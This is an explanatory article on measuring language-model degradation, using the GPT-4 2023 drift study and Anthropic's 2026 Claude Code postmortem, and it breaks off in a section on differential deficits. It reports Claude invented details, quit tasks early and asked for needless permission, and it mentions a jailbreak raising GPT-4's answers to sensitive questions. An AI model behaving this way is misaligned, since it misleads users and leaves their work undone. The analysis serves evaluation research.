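# Uniform and Selective Degradation of Language-Model Capabilities, and How to Test for Directional Distortion

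## What uniform, selective and directional degradation mean

In work on language models, degradation means a loss of performance after someone changes a working model. Developers often retrain a model to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or alter the software and settings through which people use it. Suppose the model's scores in mathematics and code fall after one of these changes. The model may have become worse at everything, including skills that nobody tested. It may have lost something specific to those two domains. Or it may have become worse only at those tests, while remaining as good as before at the work those tests are meant to measure.

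Directional degradation need not lower any score. For example, a model may make as many mistakes on politically sensitive questions as before, but the mistakes now mostly favour one side instead of being spread across both.

### Tests, training and compression

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model can score above zero by guessing. With four options this guessing level is 25% (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*), so a fall from 45% to 35% removes half of the model's margin above guessing. A benchmark score is also only a proxy for useful work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and real-world performance. One cause is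 contamination, where a model has trained on questions that are later used to test it. If a change to the model erodes memorized answers, the score drops even though the model's skill on new problems may be unchanged.

Language models acquire most of their abilities in pre-training, where they learn to predict the next piece of text in very large collections of writing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on examples of good answers, thousands to millions of them according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank a model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict those rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model toward answers the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO)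 skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs.

Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning steps before giving a final answer. More steps usually help in mathematics and code, so a provider that cuts the reasoning short can lower scores without changing the model itself. Compression, by contrast, changes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Pruning sets some weights to zero, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits.

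### Capability and behaviour

A model's *capability* is what it can do with the best available prompting or after light further training. Its *behaviour* is what it does on a given prompt, which may be well below its capability.

A model can lose most of its accuracy on a task while keeping nearly all the underlying knowledge, as an experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) shows. The researchers took a model with nearly 100% accuracy on one task and trained it on a second. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the first task had dropped to around 10%. They then retrained the model on half of the old task's data and tested it on knowledge from the other half, which the retraining could not have supplied. After this retraining, accuracy was close to 100% for versions of the model taken throughout those 150 steps, and 96% for the version from the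 end of training on the second task. This test was also stricter, since it required the whole answer to be exact, while the test that showed the drop to 10% checked only the first token (a word or piece of a word). *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) concludes more generally that accuracy at a single point in training cannot show whether knowledge is gone or merely hidden.

### The four hypotheses

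When a changed model scores worse, or answers differently, four hypotheses are worth keeping separate.

1. *Equal loss everywhere*, or uniform degradation: every domain loses the same amount. The claim has no content until someone names the scale (percentage points, fraction of the score, or underlying ability), because equal steps on one scale are unequal steps on another, a difficulty that *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises for every measure of AI progress.
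2. *Common-cause loss*: the losses differ between tasks, but one overall strength of damage accounts for all of them, because some tasks are more sensitive to damage than others.
3. *Selective degradation*: a domain loses more than the common cause predicts for it.
4. *Directional distortion*: answers move systematically toward one side, as opposed to picking up errors that scatter.

Equal loss is a special case of common-cause loss where all tasks are equally sensitive. Common-cause loss is also a special case, of selective degradation where the extra loss is zero. Directional distortion is separate from these three and can occur with any of them or alone.

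A simple model from educational testing makes the definitions exact. The chance of a correct answer on task *t* rises with the gap between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty *b*:

$$P_t = \sigma\big(a_t(\theta - b_t)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The factor *a* is the task's discriminating power, or how strongly the score responds to differences in ability. Setting *a* to 1 for every task gives the Rasch model, which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) presents as the simplest form. Where guessing is possible, the curve starts at the guessing level instead of 0. Ho and colleagues fitted the version with a separate *a* for each benchmark to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organization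 that tracks AI progress, uses such curves in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

Under a common cause, a single ability falls from θ to θ − δ. The effect is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. On task *t* the log-odds equal *a*(θ − *b*), so subtracting "after" from "before" leaves

$$a_t(\theta - b_t) - a_t(\theta - \delta - b_t) = a_t\,\delta.$$

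Difficulty cancels out. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) relies on the same cancellation to compare how well models handle one question in different languages. It gives each model a separate ability for each language and each subset of questions, while holding the question's difficulty fixed. Selective degradation has the same form. In domain *D*, ability falls by δ + *s*, where *s* is an additional loss specific to that domain, so the log-odds fall by *a*(δ + *s*). The hypothesis is that *s* > 0.

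A single before-and-after comparison cannot test the common-cause hypothesis if the sensitivities are chosen to fit that same comparison, because some choice of sensitivities will fit any pattern of losses. The sensitivities have to come from other data, such as measurements of other models or other kinds of damage.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, model the fraction of above-chance accuracy kept on a task as exp(−*n·h*), where *h* is the strength of the damage, common to all tasks, and *n* is the task's fragility. They measured the fragilities under random damage, estimated the strength of a given pruning or quantization from four calibration tasks, and predicted the accuracy left on twelve others. Their predictions were typically off by 11 to 12 percentage points, while assuming that every capability loses the same fraction gave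 errors of 20 to 21 points. Equal loss is therefore a poor default assumption, at least for tasks with short answers. The order of fragility held less well on longer tasks such as code and multi-step reasoning, which are the tasks people most often worry about.

### What each hypothesis looks like in scores

An invented model scores 80% in mathematics, in code and on sensitive questions. On the sensitive questions, 10% of its answers err toward side A of a dispute and 10% toward side B. The table gives its scores after a change, under each hypothesis. The common-cause row follows from the formula with an ability loss of 0.5 and discriminating powers of 1 for mathematics, 2 for code and 0.5 for sensitive questions. The selective row adds a loss of 0.5 in code alone.

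| Hypothesis | Mathematics | Code | Sensitive questions | Sensitive errors toward A / toward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loss (10 percentage points) | 70% | 70% | 70% | 15% / 15% |
| Common-cause loss | 71% | 60% | 76% | 12% / 12% |
| Selective degradation (code) | 71% | 35% | 76% | 12% / 12% |
| Directional distortion (sensitive questions) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 18% / 2% |

In the common-cause row, the code score drops more because it is more sensitive to the same loss of ability, though a reader who saw only the scores would probably conclude that something had gone wrong with code in particular. In the selective row, the code score drops from 80% to 35%. The common cause predicts a drop to 60%, so only the remaining 25 points are evidence of a problem specific to code.

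The last row would pass any check that looks only at accuracy. Directional error can be measured by scoring each answer 0 if it is right, +1 if it errs toward A and −1 if it errs toward B, then averaging the scores. At 80% accuracy, this average can lie anywhere between −0.2 and +0.2. In the example it moves from 0 to +0.16 while accuracy does not change. The measurement also needs questions whose right answers fall on both sides. If they all fall on one side, every error must be toward the other, and a change in the model's default guess looks like lost skill. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argues that this happened when a widely shared study tested GPT-4's mathematics only on prime numbers.

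In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) make a related split, dividing a model's error on each question into bias and variance. They ask each question many times, usually at least 30. In a multiple-choice test, bias is a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to pick different answers on different attempts. A stable slant requires bias in this sense, but bias alone does not establish one. A model could be consistently wrong about a hundred questions in a hundred unrelated ways, and the signed errors would cancel. Directional distortion requires the consistent errors to point the same way along an axis that matters, which the tester has to choose.

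Errors that lean in one direction don't prove that anyone intended them to. When Wang and Bagci damaged models at random, the wrong answers shifted toward familiar ones. On multiple-choice questions, the most common wrong option drew 48 to 62% of the errors, compared with 33% expected by chance.

The ability-minus-difficulty formula cannot represent a tendency such as caution, because in that formula more is always better. A model with too little caution helps with dangerous requests, but too much makes it refuse harmless ones. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper limit, between which a tendency does no harm. This range is wider for some items than for others. A system asked to choose between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with $101 will fail if it has even a slight preference for red, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a much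 stronger preference will make it fail. A test made of easy choices like the second can therefore miss a mild preference entirely.

### Can one ability fall alone?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but this does not by itself settle whether selective losses are plausible. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten benchmarks across 156 models and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.68 for pairs from different categories, not far below the 0.79 for pairs from the same category. Other analyses find more structure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early study of 29 models that separated comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, with only moderate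 correlations between them.

These figures compare different models, and newer models with more computing power behind them are better at nearly everything. The abilities within a single model may still improve or decline separately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and a "contingent" world, in which abilities are separate but scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark tables look much the same in both. The essay finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker dimension that distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which are strong at agentic tasks (those requiring many actions) and less so at advanced mathematics. If abilities are separate enough for a developer to raise one without the others, it should also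 be possible to damage one without the others. The correlations make common-cause loss a sensible first guess, but they are weak evidence against a selective loss in any particular case.

### The alignment tax

An *alignment tax* is the capability a model loses when it is trained to be safe or helpful. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to 2021 work by Askell and colleagues. For reasoning models, the usual name is "safety tax", after *Safety Tax* (2025), which found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that restoring its safety then reduced its reasoning ability.

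Definitions of "alignment tax" vary in ways that affect its measured size. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* uses the term for any extra burden of aligning a system, including staff time and delay, and calls the lost capability a "performance tax". It notes that this tax can be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores. By contrast, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes in its definition the claim that safety training "inevitably" sacrifices general performance, which assumes the answer to an empirical question.

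The formulas also differ. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the score after safety training from the score before it, so a gain counts as a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the same difference for reasoning tasks but sets it to zero whenever the model improves. If a researcher applies that rule to each benchmark separately, random variation alone will produce a tax, because it raises some scores and lowers others, and only the drops count.

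Neither formula shows which of the four hypotheses is true. Each gives one number for a whole collection of tasks, so a gain in mathematics can offset a loss in code, and a slant in the answers may not affect that number at all.

### Remedies and trust

The right repair depends on what caused the degradation. If the model retains the knowledge and only its behaviour has shifted, a small repair may be enough. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that 50 to 100 training examples are often sufficient, and attributes the apparent loss to a disturbance in the first few tokens of an answer, which largely determine the rest. Restoring knowledge that has been lost requires extensive retraining on full datasets. If compression has caused a loss across domains, compressing less should help all of them, whereas extra training on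 code would address only the loss in code.

Fixing a selective loss requires finding its specific cause. Sun, Zhang and colleagues address one possible cause, interference between safety training and the weights that support general skills. Their method estimates which directions of change in the weights matter for those skills and removes them from each safety update. They also list causes that the method would not necessarily fix, including badly calibrated refusals and sensitivity to the choice of benchmark. For example, if a model's code score fell because it now refuses more coding requests, protecting its programming knowledge will not make it answer them. Training on general tasks may likewise fail to fix directional distortion, because it can reduce the number of errors while leaving the remaining ones in the same direction.

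The diagnosis also determines how far users can trust the model in an untested domain, such as tax law or an unusual programming language. If the loss has a common cause and we know how sensitive similar tasks are to it, a few measurements in other domains support a rough forecast. If the loss is selective, good scores in other domains are much weaker evidence, because the untested domain may be the damaged one. Scattered errors tend to show up as disagreement when a user asks the same question several times, and combining the answers reduces the error. A consistent slant appears in every answer, so the user needs an outside standard to detect it.

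## GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Code in 2026

People who use a hosted model often say that it has got worse, but they can rarely check, because the provider controls the weights, the settings and the surrounding software and can change any of them without notice. Two cases left enough evidence to work out much of what happened. In 2023 three researchers compared dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found steep drops in mathematics and code. In 2026 Anthropic investigated complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, and published its findings. Neither case demonstrated a loss of capability. Much of the trouble in both came from how the models behaved on particular prompts or how the software ran the models.

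### GPT-4 from March to June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered both versions through its API, which lets other programs call a model. The researchers kept the default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) and set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to a low 0.1.

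For mathematics, the researchers gave each model 1,000 whole numbers, half prime and half composite, and asked whether each was prime. They also asked 500 questions about how many "happy" numbers lie in a short interval, and counted only exact answers as correct. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. In both tests they told the models to think step by step, and they later repeated the tests without that instruction.

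For code, they used 50 recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and submitted each answer unedited to the site's automatic judge. An answer counted as correct if it was valid Python and passed the judge's tests. For sensitive topics, they wrote 100 questions that a model should not answer directly and labelled every response by hand. GPT-4's results were as follows.

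| Test | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | Accuracy, step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| | Accuracy, no steps requested | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Happy numbers (500 questions) | Accuracy, step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| | Accuracy, no steps requested | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Code (50 problems) | Accepted as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| | Accepted after removing non-code text | 52% | 70% |
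| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered directly | 21% | 5% |

Most of the mathematical loss disappears when the prompt does not ask for steps. On primes, the fall shrinks from 32.9 percentage points to 8.6, and on happy numbers, a fall of 48.4 points becomes a gain of 5. This is probably because the June version of GPT-4 had mostly stopped writing out its work when asked to, and so lost the benefit of doing so. With the step-by-step prompt, its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June on primes, and from 2,164 to 10 on happy numbers.

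This comparison cannot rule out some loss of ability as well. Guessing gives 50% on primes, so a model that scores 59.6% without steps can fall only 9.6 points before it reaches chance. On happy numbers, the June version nearly always answered 0 or 1, and its score may mostly reflect how often 1 is the correct answer.

GPT-3.5 instead improved between March and June, from 49.6% to 76.2% on primes and from 30.6% to 48.2% on happy numbers. In March it tended to write "No" before reasoning, and sometimes then reached the correct "Yes", which the scoring did not count. In June it reasoned first. A change in whether a model answers before or after reasoning can therefore look like a large change in mathematical skill.

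The wider set of tests shows that GPT-4 did not decline equally on every task. Its score fell from 86.6% to 82.4% on questions from the US medical licensing exam but improved slightly on visual puzzles. On questions that required several searches of Wikipedia, its exact-match score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. That gain was also partly due to format. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer, but the software running the searches could not parse its reply.

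Chen and colleagues suggest that a weaker tendency to follow instructions explains many of these changes. This would be a common cause in behaviour, though not necessarily in ability. In one test, the share of answers in the required format fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version capitalized a word inside the brackets. But on three simple text-formatting instructions, compliance changed by only −2, +4 and −1 points. It fell by 24 points when they combined two of those instructions, to remove quotation marks and to add a comma to each word. A common cause could produce this pattern if it affects combined instructions more, but the study doesn't independently measure whether it does. The improvement in the Wikipedia test also fits poorly with a general decline in following instructions.

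### The primes-only test and its revision

The first version of the paper tested primality on 500 numbers, all of them prime. Popular Science's *ChatGPT's accuracy has gotten worse, study shows* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from nearly 98% in March to 2.4% in June. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. They found that it almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, and concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their own test, and the drop in accuracy shrank from about 95 points to 33.

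The two sides still disagree about March, partly because they tested composites of different difficulty. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5, so the last digit alone shows that they are composite. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Only about 5% of the composites in the range meet those criteria.

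Suppose a model rejects every number that ends in an even digit or 5 and calls the rest prime. It would score about 67% on the random composites and 100% on the primes, for an overall accuracy of about 84%. GPT-4 in March scored 70% on the composites and 84% overall. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way, but the transcripts make it plausible. GPT-4 correctly rejected 16450 for being even and 9175 for being divisible by 5, but it called 4323 prime after wrongly stating that 3 does not divide it. Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed that it would list a number's possible factors and then skip the divisions. Both findings can therefore be right, because the March version could tell primes from easy composites but could do little with hard ones.

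Narayanan and Kapoor's other main objection concerned code. The June version wrapped its programs in the marks that chat windows use to format code, so the judge rejected them. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-4 solved 26 of the 50 problems in March and 35 in June. With so few problems, the 95% interval for the improvement is about −1 to +37 percentage points, treating the two sets of answers as independent. This is good evidence against a large loss of programming skill and weaker evidence of a gain. The formatting still mattered in practice, because the prompt had asked for only the code and any program that ran the answers directly would have failed.

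### Sensitivity and response bias

On a yes/no test, a single accuracy figure combines the model's *sensitivity*, which is how well it tells primes from composites, with its *response bias*, which is its tendency to give one answer whatever the number. Separating them requires the confusion matrix, which counts each answer for primes and composites. Chen and colleagues report these counts as percentages for GPT-4 with step-by-step prompting.

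| Version and type of number | Called prime | Called composite | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, 500 primes | 488 | 9 | 3 |
| March, 500 composites | 147 | 352 | 1 |
| June, 500 primes | 12 | 488 | 0 |
| June, 500 composites | 1 | 499 | 0 |

In June GPT-4 judged 2.4% of primes and 99.8% of composites correctly. It called 98.7% of all the numbers composite (the paper reports 99.7%, an addition error). A test of only composites would have shown accuracy rise from 70.4% to 99.8%.

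Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, turns these counts into separate measures of sensitivity and bias. Let *H* be the share of primes that the model calls prime (the hit rate), and *F* the share of composites that it calls prime (the false-alarm rate). The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes about 1.96. Then

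$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big).$$

D-prime measures sensitivity. It is zero when the model outputs "prime" equally often for primes and composites. The criterion *c* measures bias. Here, a negative value means a bias toward "prime" and a positive value means a bias toward "composite".

| | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 97.6% | 29.4% | 2.52 | −0.72 |
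| June | 2.4% | 0.2% | 0.90 | +2.43 |

The bias reversed and became much stronger, as Narayanan and Kapoor had said, but sensitivity also fell. Under the method's assumptions, an unbiased model with March's d-prime would score about 90% on a balanced test, and one with June's would score about 67%. Without the bias, the drop would be about 22 points instead of the observed 33.

June's d-prime of 0.90 is fragile, because *z* changes very fast when a rate is close to 0 or 1, and GPT-4 called only one of the 500 composites prime. If it had called two of them prime, d-prime would have been 0.67. With three it would have been 0.53, and with none it would have been infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of "prime" answers and 1 to each total, which lowers June's d-prime to 0.79. GPT-4 almost certainly kept some sensitivity, since 12 of the 13 numbers it called prime in June were prime.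 If it had picked those numbers at random, a result that good would occur about once in 600 tries.

The March version's d-prime of 2.52 has a different weakness, in that it depends on the easy composites. If that version called nearly every hard composite prime, as Narayanan and Kapoor report, its d-prime on those numbers would be far lower.

The change on this test therefore combines a directional distortion toward "composite" with a real loss of sensitivity under one prompt. It is weak evidence about capability, because nobody searched for the prompt that works best with the June version. Narayanan and Kapoor expected capabilities to stay largely the same, reasoning that these come from pre-training, which developers don't repeat, and that fine-tuning mostly changes behaviour. This is reasonable, but fine-tuning can also damage a model, and they did not test for such damage. Their narrower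 conclusion, that the study gives no evidence of a lost capability, is sound.

GPT-4's answer rate on the sensitive questions fell from 21% to 5%, which is an improvement because the model should decline all 100 of them. With a popular jailbreak added (a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards), the rate also fell over the same period, from 78% to 31%. Neither figure measures whether GPT-4 also began to decline harmless questions, or whether its remaining answers leaned to one side.

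A test using 1,506 opinion-poll questions is more relevant to political slant. Between March and June, GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% to about 22%. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its opinions changed. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of them in March and 7.0% in June, so chance alone does not explain the shift. The study did not establish which way the opinions moved, so it does not show a political slant.

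### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Chen and colleagues could rerun both versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI had kept them available, but users of Claude Code had no similar access to earlier versions. Claude Code combines a model with a *harness*, the software around it that supplies the system prompt, manages the conversation's memory, gives access to tools and sets how much the model reasons. Changing any of these can alter the results even if the model stays the same.

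In an April 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness.

| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
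| Instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users could raise the setting again, but most left it at the default.

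The bug came from a change meant to make resuming an old session cost less. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools.

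The writing instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not name it or say whether the drop was 3 percentage points or 3% of the score. When many evaluations are run, one may well drop by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop.

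The bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and it got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. An internal experiment with message queues made it harder to reproduce, as did an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning. That change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The reasons the tests missed the bug had little to do with the model's score on any fixed set of problems. Finding the cause took more than a week.

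The trouble looked like a broad decline because the three changes affected different users on different dates. Someone who worked in short sessions might have noticed only the lower effort, while someone who resumed long sessions also encountered the bug. None of the three changes was active from April 10 to April 16, and then a new problem began. A user who remembered only that March and April had gone badly could easily feel that one model was getting worse. Early on, Anthropic also had difficulty distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

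This evidence doesn't show that coding suffered more than other skills. Reduced effort and lost memory should hurt any task with many steps, but people mostly use Claude Code for programming. They may therefore have seen a common-cause loss in only one domain. Anthropic published no comparison across domains that could confirm this.

### The dispute over the user logs

Before the postmortem appeared, Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD, published an analysis of her team's records. It covered more than 6,800 sessions, nearly 235,000 tool calls and nearly 18,000 blocks of reasoning, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. An automatic check for Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission went from catching no incidents in early March to catching about 10 a day. Claw Times, relaying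 a report in The Register, adds that the average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2.

As part of the analysis, Laurenzo estimated that the model's depth of reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code at Anthropic, objected on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny) that a February change had hidden the reasoning from the screen and from locally stored transcripts without reducing it. Someone analyzing those transcripts could therefore wrongly conclude that the model was reasoning less.

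This objection is strong against the estimate of reasoning depth, but it does not apply to the counts of reads and abandoned work, which do not depend on seeing the reasoning. But those counts come from one team whose tasks may have changed over the period, and nobody repeated a fixed set of tasks on each date. A count of zero before March could also mean that the team had not yet started counting. The timing of the rise does fit the introduction of the lower effort setting, which began on March 4 according to Anthropic and March 3 according to Cherny.

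The estimated fall in reasoning depth, if real, came too early for any of the three changes in the postmortem to explain it. Cherny named another possible influence, a setting called adaptive thinking that became the default on February 9 and lets the model decide how long to reason. In a later post, he described five transcripts from a user who had sent every request at high effort. Claude had invented details, such as a version number and a list of software packages, in turns where it did no reasoning, but was correct in turns where it reasoned deeply. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking had allotted too little reasoning to the turns with invented details. Five transcripts chosen by a dissatisfied user can't show how often this happened, but they suggest that the three changes in the postmortem were not the only cause of the problems.

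Users also shared benchmark results that seemed to show a decline. Techzine reports that the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the compared runs had used different sets of tests, and that the differences were small on the tests they shared. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026), a blog entry on the postmortem, concluded that the complaints were based on real problems and that the models were not to blame. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second rests mainly on Anthropic's statement that its API and the systems running its models were unaffected, which outsiders could not directly verify.

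### Detecting a silent change

Outsiders can, however, test whether a model's answers have changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the API in question and from a reference, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date.

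Their test compares answers position by position. Let *k* be the number of positions at which two answers to one prompt have the same token, *y* and *y′* two answers from the reference, and *w* and *w′* two from the API. The distance between the sources is

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(w,w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,w)].$$

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If both sources have the same distribution of answers, answers agree as often between sources as within each one, and the distance is zero. To check whether a measured distance could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much.

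With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical alteration in about three-quarters of trials. The alterations were quantization and watermarking (leaving a hidden statistical mark in the text). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (points of access to a model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

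A detected difference does not measure lost quality. On a coding benchmark, differences in distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in differences in accuracy. A tester also can't infer where a change does harm from the domain in which it shows up. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code, their test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles. So a retrained model can differ detectably on every topic while losing useful skill in only one, or in none.

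Later methods made it much cheaper to monitor a model continuously. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to its possible first tokens. In their experiments, this method detected a single step of fine-tuning. They estimated that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. They monitored 189 endpoints, many for over four months, and found 37 suspected changes. Of the providers they asked, two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method cannot distinguish an update to the model from a change in the software or hardware. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities it needs.

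For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes from the answers alone. The method uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero the model normally repeats its top choice, but near a tie, tiny numerical variations make it alternate between the two. A very small change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. Finding such prompts requires only sending many short random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce different outputs. Over 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the method flagged lasting changes on eight. One provider's public changelog confirmed that the provider had caused one of these changes by redirecting requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

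A provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a provider substituted another model for 20% of the answers, model equality testing did no better than chance. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt and uses prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider cannot easily recognize them and give them better answers. The test ranks each answer among many from a trusted copy of the model, and every rank is equally likely if the two models are the same.

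Honest providers complicate all of this, because they choose different temperatures, penalties for repetition and default system prompts. A tester who compares them with one fixed reference may accuse a provider that serves the right model. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this by scoring how surprising each answer is to a local copy of the advertised model:

$$Z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

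Here *s* is the surprise of each returned token, and *H* and σ² are the mean and variance of the surprise under the copy's predictions at that point. The method first picks the temperature that centres the whole batch's scores on zero, which removes most of the effect of a provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate settings would produce.

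When 10% of 200 requests were diverted to a substitute model, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that served the advertised model. The two earlier tests, adapted and calibrated to tolerate the same range of settings, never detected a 10% substitution in the comparisons where they could run. In one combination, *API-TAIL* also never detected the substitute, which was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. The method needs the weights of the advertised model, so outsiders cannot apply it to Claude or to OpenAI's closed models.

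*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes such substitution from drift, where the provider keeps the same model under the same name but changes its configuration. The Claude Code case is close to drift, but a monitor on Anthropic's API would have detected no change in March 2026 because, by Anthropic's account, the API had not changed. A tester would have had to send requests through Claude Code itself to detect the lower effort setting or the bug. For the bug, the tester would also have had to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then resume it.

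## How test difficulty and scoring scale can make a uniform loss look selective

Suppose the prompts suit both versions of a model, the scoring ignores formatting, and the surrounding software has not changed. This rules out the causes of most of the trouble with GPT-4 and Claude Code, but the new version still scores 24 points lower in code and only 8 points lower in mathematics. It may have lost something specific to code, or the code test may respond more strongly to a general loss. Clinical psychologists faced the same ambiguity in the 1970s when they tried to establish which mental abilities schizophrenia impairs most.

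### A general deficit that looks specific

People with schizophrenia tend to do worse than healthy people on almost every kind of task, so researchers looked for *differential deficits*, tasks on which patients fell further behind than on others. Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recall that they had done such research for almost ten years when they began to suspect that some findings, including their own, merely reflected the patients' generally poor performance. A group that is worse at everything shows its largest gap on the tests with the greatest reliability and the widest spread of scores, which tend to consist of items of medium difficulty. The illness will then seem to impair the skills those tests measure more than it impairs others. Several dozen studies of differential deficit were appearing each year, and in 1973 Chapman and Chapman judged that this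 artifact obscured the findings of most of them.

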